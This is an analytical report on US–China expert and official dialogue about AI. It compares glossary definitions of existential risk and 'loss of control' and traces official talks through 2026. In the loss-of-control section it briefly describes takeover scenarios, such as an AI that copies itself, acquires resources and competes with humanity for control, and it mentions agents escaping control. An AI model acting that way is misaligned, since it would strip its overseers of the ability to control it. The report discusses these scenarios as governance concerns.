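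An event would reach the population threshold if it permanently harmed 68 million of the United States' roughly 340 million people, or 280 million of China's roughly 1.4 billion. An attack that killed 50 million people in China would not be catastrophic by this measure unless it also disabled half the country's infrastructure or environment, but a disaster that permanently injured 80,000 of Iceland's roughly 400,000 people would be.

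The global threshold is about 1.6 billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. China has about 17% of the world's population, so even a war that killed everyone there would not reach the threshold. A war that killed everyone in both China and the United States, about 21% of the world's population, would just exceed it.

A cyberattack that shut down half the world's infrastructure for a day would meet the American definition's infrastructure threshold and count as existential, even if nobody died and engineers then restored service. Philosophers usually reserve "existential" for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The American definition would include extinction but doesn't require it. It also leaves out probability, so a government can't use it to judge whether a risk is likely enough to deserve attention.

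The thresholds seem to come from Cold War nuclear planning. Brookings cites page 175 of *How Much Is Enough?* by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who both worked at the Pentagon in the 1960s. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book explains that American officials wanted to be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry in retaliation for a nuclear attack, which they called "assured destruction".

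Pentagon analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21% and 72%. Further warheads added less and less damage for the money.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was therefore setting a standard for how much damage the United States had to be able to threaten, not measuring how much damage a society could survive. According to the State Department, McNamara made this judgment and the president and Congress accepted it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* says that McNamara's staff made "some arbitrary assumptions" to work out how much nuclear force was necessary.

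Brookings also changed what the numbers measure. The Cold War standard required both deaths and the destruction of industry. The glossary counts permanent harm, replaces industry with infrastructure or livable environment, and requires meeting only one of the two thresholds. It applies the same percentages to the whole world. Brookings doesn't explain why a standard for deterring the Soviet Union should also define a global AI disaster.

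A search did not find the text of the Chinese definitions. CISS's web page for its second edition describes the exchange of terms but doesn't reproduce the definitions, so it is unclear whether the Chinese team used numerical thresholds.

### Loss of control

The teams' newest entries differ most clearly over ordinary malfunctions. The Americans define loss of control as a situation in which humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It may result from misalignment, where the system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or from an ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

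Li Qiang wrote the Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and started from the ordinary meaning of "control". Under the resulting definition, either the system fails to operate according to the objectives humans intended, or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

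A software error might cause a military supply system to start sending ammunition to the wrong base, and staff might notice within minutes, switch it off and correct the orders by hand. The Americans would call this a malfunction because people could see what the system was doing and stop it. Under Li's definition, it would be a loss of control because the system failed to follow its intended objectives. Misalignment alone can qualify as loss of control in the Chinese entry, while in the American entry it is a possible cause.

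This difference could matter if officials adopted the terms. Xiao and colleagues report that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. If that dialogue produced a promise to report every loss of control, China might expect notices about faults that the United States considered routine, and could interpret not receiving them as concealment.

The Chinese entry also includes the spread of weapons knowledge. Li quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government document that Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* dates to September 2025. The framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. If a terrorist got accurate instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot, an American would normally call it misuse, but under the Chinese entry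 it would be a loss of control even if the developer could shut down the chatbot at any time.

This part doesn't fit well with Li's two-part definition. The chatbot may be doing exactly what its user wants, and its developer can still intervene, but the knowledge has escaped control. The Chinese language may contribute to the overlap. In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao Xingyu (2026) of Wuhan University points out that Chinese technical writing uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". Safety concerns unintended harm, while security concerns attacks by an adversary. An "AI *anquan*" framework can therefore cover both a software fault and a terrorist's chemistry question and still appear to address a single subject. Zhao wants academic authors to use a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

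The framework also describes a much more extreme scenario, in which an AI suddenly becomes far more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control. The Americans also mention self-replication and self-improvement, so both teams cover the kind of AI takeover that worries many safety researchers. Neither definition requires the system to be conscious.

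Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international law applies to state-backed armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of an action only if it directly ordered that action. An army that planned a drone swarm's mission could therefore have overall control of the swarm, but not effective control of a strike that the swarm launched autonomously. Li doesn't say which test should decide whether the army had lost control.

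The American glossary has a separate term, "out of control AI-powered military crisis," for cases where people control the machine but not the consequences. These include crises in which governments can't tell which of their own actions will escalate the situation, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose. For example, a drone might sink a patrol boat by mistake and then obey an order to return home. Its operators would still control the drone, even if neither government knew how to end the confrontation.

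### Why the definitions differ

Dong Ting, who joined the dialogue through the terminology working group in 2023, thinks the differences are useful. Dong told the webinar that when the group discussed meaningful human control, it was seeking a consensus definition and also mapping how each country's technological traditions, security culture and perceptions of risk shaped its understanding of AI. Dong also said that discussing terms gave the two sides a way to keep talking when more substantive dialogue had become difficult.

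The published lists give definitions without the discussions behind them, so they don't show how these influences produced any particular definition. Some differences have simpler explanations. The Pentagon defined autonomous weapons for a directive that its staff use to determine which weapons need special review, while China wrote its five features for an international negotiation in which it wanted to limit any ban.

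Dong has since put more weight on such interests. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (September 2025), Dong argued that defining AI risk had become a matter of international competition, with countries and companies promoting accounts that suited them. Dong still saw this competition as a necessary way to learn about an uncertain technology, not just an obstacle to governance.

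The glossaries are most useful for working out what to ask. An American who has read both entries on loss of control knows to ask a Chinese counterpart whether anyone could still switch the system off. But neither government has to use the terms as the glossaries define them. If the two governments promised in a joint statement to prevent "loss of control" without defining it, each could keep its own meaning and claim to have complied.

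## Links to official US–China talks on AI

The two governments have met to discuss AI far less often than the Tsinghua–Brookings experts have. The experts had already met eight times when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue on 15 November 2023. The Biden administration held one session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The next known session was in September 2026, and the experts held five rounds between the two.

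### Geneva and after

Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments announced no agreement and no date for a second meeting.

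Ryan Hass called the talks "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva two years later. He said the diplomats had not prepared, so the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. Hass was at Brookings by then and no longer in government, but the two official accounts support him, showing that one delegation had come to discuss dangerous uses of AI and the other to discuss access to technology.

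Hass wanted diplomats to settle the agenda and expected results before the delegations met. He thought the most pressing subject was AI's ability to amplify cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. R. David Edelman said the Chinese were among those who had raised concerns about combining AI and biology, but he doubted that the two presidents could discuss anything so sensitive.

Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify compliance, and their officials held no further AI session before Biden left office.

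Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation, but neither government announced talks. The two leaders agreed to start a governmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Hass noted that they already expected to meet again in September, which put pressure on their officials to make some progress by then.

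### The talks of 2026

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first discussion of AI under the new dialogue in New York in September 2026, CCTV News (2026) reported from a commerce ministry briefing. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, which also covered tariffs. The ministry said that follow-up would stay within the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

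On 21 September, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed on a formal channel that would include an emergency hotline, and wanted a common view of major risks such as AI agents that escape control. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

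The US and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese text used "AI" and said "in November 2026".

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the plans for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

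The scope of that agreement is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, the second that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and the third that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version would forbid a patrol drone from picking out and destroying a single truck by itself, but the other two would probably allow it, since destroying one truck is hardly a major operation.

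The Chinese account is more general and does not mention a military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi may have accepted the commitment that Bessent described, or Bessent may have interpreted a general remark as a military one. A joint text would settle the question, but neither government is known to have published one.

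There is also no known public confirmation that a separate session of the AI dialogue took place in November. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next session as scheduled for that month. The officials may have met in Shenzhen around the time of the summit without announcing it.

### How the experts could have influenced officials

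According to the argument that the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue influenced these talks, experts explore ideas that their governments can disown, the ideas reach officials, and the officials use them.

The Tsinghua and Brookings teams reached understandings on military AI years before the US and Chinese governments discussed it. In 2024 Brookings said the teams had worked discreetly, in part to help the two governments "gain confidence in dealing directly with each other". An official who disliked an idea from the dialogue could ignore it without having to reject a foreign government's proposal.

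The evidence for the second step is fairly good, though most of it comes from participants. Xiao Qian and Zhu Rongsheng wrote that the organisers invited official observers and sent summaries to government departments. Brookings published its advice to officials in April 2024, a few weeks before the Geneva talks. In October 2026 it hosted a discussion, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

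Participants' careers are limited evidence that the experts' ideas reached government. Hass, Edelman and Colin Kahl had all worked in government, so they knew how officials think and whom to call. But the best-documented moves are from government into the dialogue, which show only that official experience reached the experts. A participant who later took a government post and worked on the AI talks would be better evidence.

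The new talks are also led by economic officials, He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, whose meeting was part of a trade negotiation. The dialogue's best-known American members come from defence and diplomacy, and several of its Chinese members have military backgrounds. Their advice may have to pass through another department before it reaches the two officials.

For the third step, one test is to compare what Brookings recommended in 2024 with what the governments announced in 2026.

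| Brookings' advice, April 2024 | Official outcome, September–November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep human oversight and judgment over military AI, to avoid unintended escalation | Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement; Xinhua's account mentions only human control of AI in general |
| Discuss AI-aided attacks on hospitals, dams, power grids and air traffic control | No specific measure known |
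| Discuss AI-aided development and release of pathogens | No specific measure known |
| Decide which channels to use when a deepfake from one country spreads in the other | A channel for AI incidents, with no public definition of an incident |
| Consider how to label AI-generated media | No specific measure known |

The dialogue and the official talks overlap somewhat, but mostly on subjects that almost any adviser would have suggested. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so officials could have thought of one for AI without a think tank's help. Kyle Chan of Brookings also proposed his hotline for attacks by non-state actors, while Bessent spoke of AI agents escaping control.

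The 2024 list does not include pre-release testing, which Bessent put on the November agenda, although Brookings did recommend, in general terms, "safety measures" for advanced systems.

The evidence for a link would be much stronger if an official text adopted one of the dialogue's more unusual ideas, such as Kahl's rule that a human must approve any use of weapons during routine encounters, or the Chinese team's five levels of autonomy. Neither appears in the 2026 announcements.

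### The nuclear statement

The Lima statement is the best evidence supporters of the dialogue can cite. The experts had published a similarly worded version of the principle seven months earlier.

This sequence does not show that the experts caused the statement, because the United States had already adopted the principle. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. American officials therefore did not need the dialogue to come up with the idea or to raise it with Beijing.

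The dialogue could have helped bring about China's agreement. A Chinese team with military members had accepted the principle, which would have suggested to American officials that Beijing might accept it too. The dialogue could also have given Chinese officials an early look at the wording and time to consider it. But China may have agreed for its own reasons. The statement placed few limits on China, since it required no inspections and still allowed AI to assist with warning and planning.

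Testimony from someone who negotiated the statement but took no part in the dialogue would be the best way to choose between these explanations. No such official is known to have publicly credited the dialogue for either the Lima statement or the 2026 talks. The former American official who told DefenseScoop about similar informal contacts was describing a separate series of meetings in Thailand. That account makes it more believable that experts' ideas can reach officials this way, but it also shows that the Tsinghua–Brookings teams were not the only ones using this route.

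The Geneva meeting is evidence against a strong version of the claim. By then the experts had met nine times and Brookings had published a list of subjects for the officials to discuss, but the delegations still arrived with different expectations. Either the advice did not reach the people who planned the meeting, or their governments' aims outweighed it.

### The sceptics and Edelman's reply

Hass said he had heard doubts about Track II talks both inside government and since leaving it. The simplest doubt is that the experts have no authority. They can quickly agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons because neither team controls any.

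In the Brookings podcast, Edelman said that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than an official one, and that he hopes it contributes better ideas than officials would otherwise have. He compared it with the United Nations cybersecurity group he had served in.

The comparison with the UN group is only partly convincing. Governments chose the group's members, and the General Assembly asked it to report. When the group agreed on norms for behaviour in cyberspace in 2015, the Assembly called on states to follow them. The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue has no such route into an official process, so its ideas depend much more on personal contacts and officials' interest.

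Sceptics can also point to the wider US–China relationship, which Edelman himself called one of the main obstacles to the dialogue. Official AI talks stopped for 28 months after Geneva even though the experts kept meeting, which suggests that expert agreement cannot keep governments talking when their leaders have other priorities. The talks resumed after a decision by Trump and Xi.

The same dependence continues in 2026. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But Bessent and He are responsible for both subjects, so a quarrel over chips could easily delay the AI talks.

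Edelman says the two countries talk because of "mutual interest", not trust. The United States and the Soviet Union also discussed nuclear dangers while remaining enemies. Mutual interest explains why talks can survive hostility, but an interest in avoiding accidents may be too weak to produce commitments that limit a military. Hass added that progress is "very jagged", since some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others bring sudden advances. That may well be true, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because supporters can treat any unproductive period as preparation for the next advance.

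Another objection is that the Chinese experts have limited independence, so the Americans may be offering personal ideas in exchange for positions that Beijing has already approved. This is a serious weakness if the dialogue is meant to generate new thinking. It matters less if the aim is to learn what Beijing would accept, because an approved position is then more informative than a private opinion.

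Track II talks could also leak sensitive knowledge. For example, if an American wrote in one of the early memos on how AI systems fail that image-recognition systems often misread vehicles under netting, the Chinese military could learn not to trust its own system too much, but also how to fool an American one. The organisers can reduce the risk by keeping to published research and general principles, but this makes the discussions less useful. Edelman did not address leakage or the Chinese experts' independence in the podcast. His reply is strongest on the narrower point that officials benefit from ideas they are too busy to develop themselves.

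### What the official talks should cover

Xiao's proposed agenda differs in breadth from that of the American experts Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander. Xiao argued in September 2026 that Beijing and Washington could build AI safety despite their distrust. This is more hopeful than Xiao's reply to Kahl about the need to rebuild trust. Officials could hardly discuss the limits Xiao wants on releasing dangerous models without also discussing open-weight models.

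MacCarthy and Schonander propose an agenda of technical exchanges that leaves out open-source policy. This is closer to Hass's advice, because two delegations can prepare a session on testing methods without first settling who may publish what. It is also close to what Bessent announced for November.

Chinese state media have suggested another starting point. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, interviewed "core participants" in US–China Track II talks, without naming the series, as well as people involved in the official negotiations on the Chinese side. The negotiators said time had been very short in September and that they planned to take up specific issues in November. In the article, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account proposed three tasks:

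- agreeing on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- deciding which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report
- connecting the talks to wider discussions in which more countries take part

Only the second of these clearly matches Bessent's plans, so the two sides may again have had different agendas in mind. The experts' glossaries address the first problem. The officials who run the incident channel would need to settle it before deciding whether an ordinary malfunction calls for a message to the other side.
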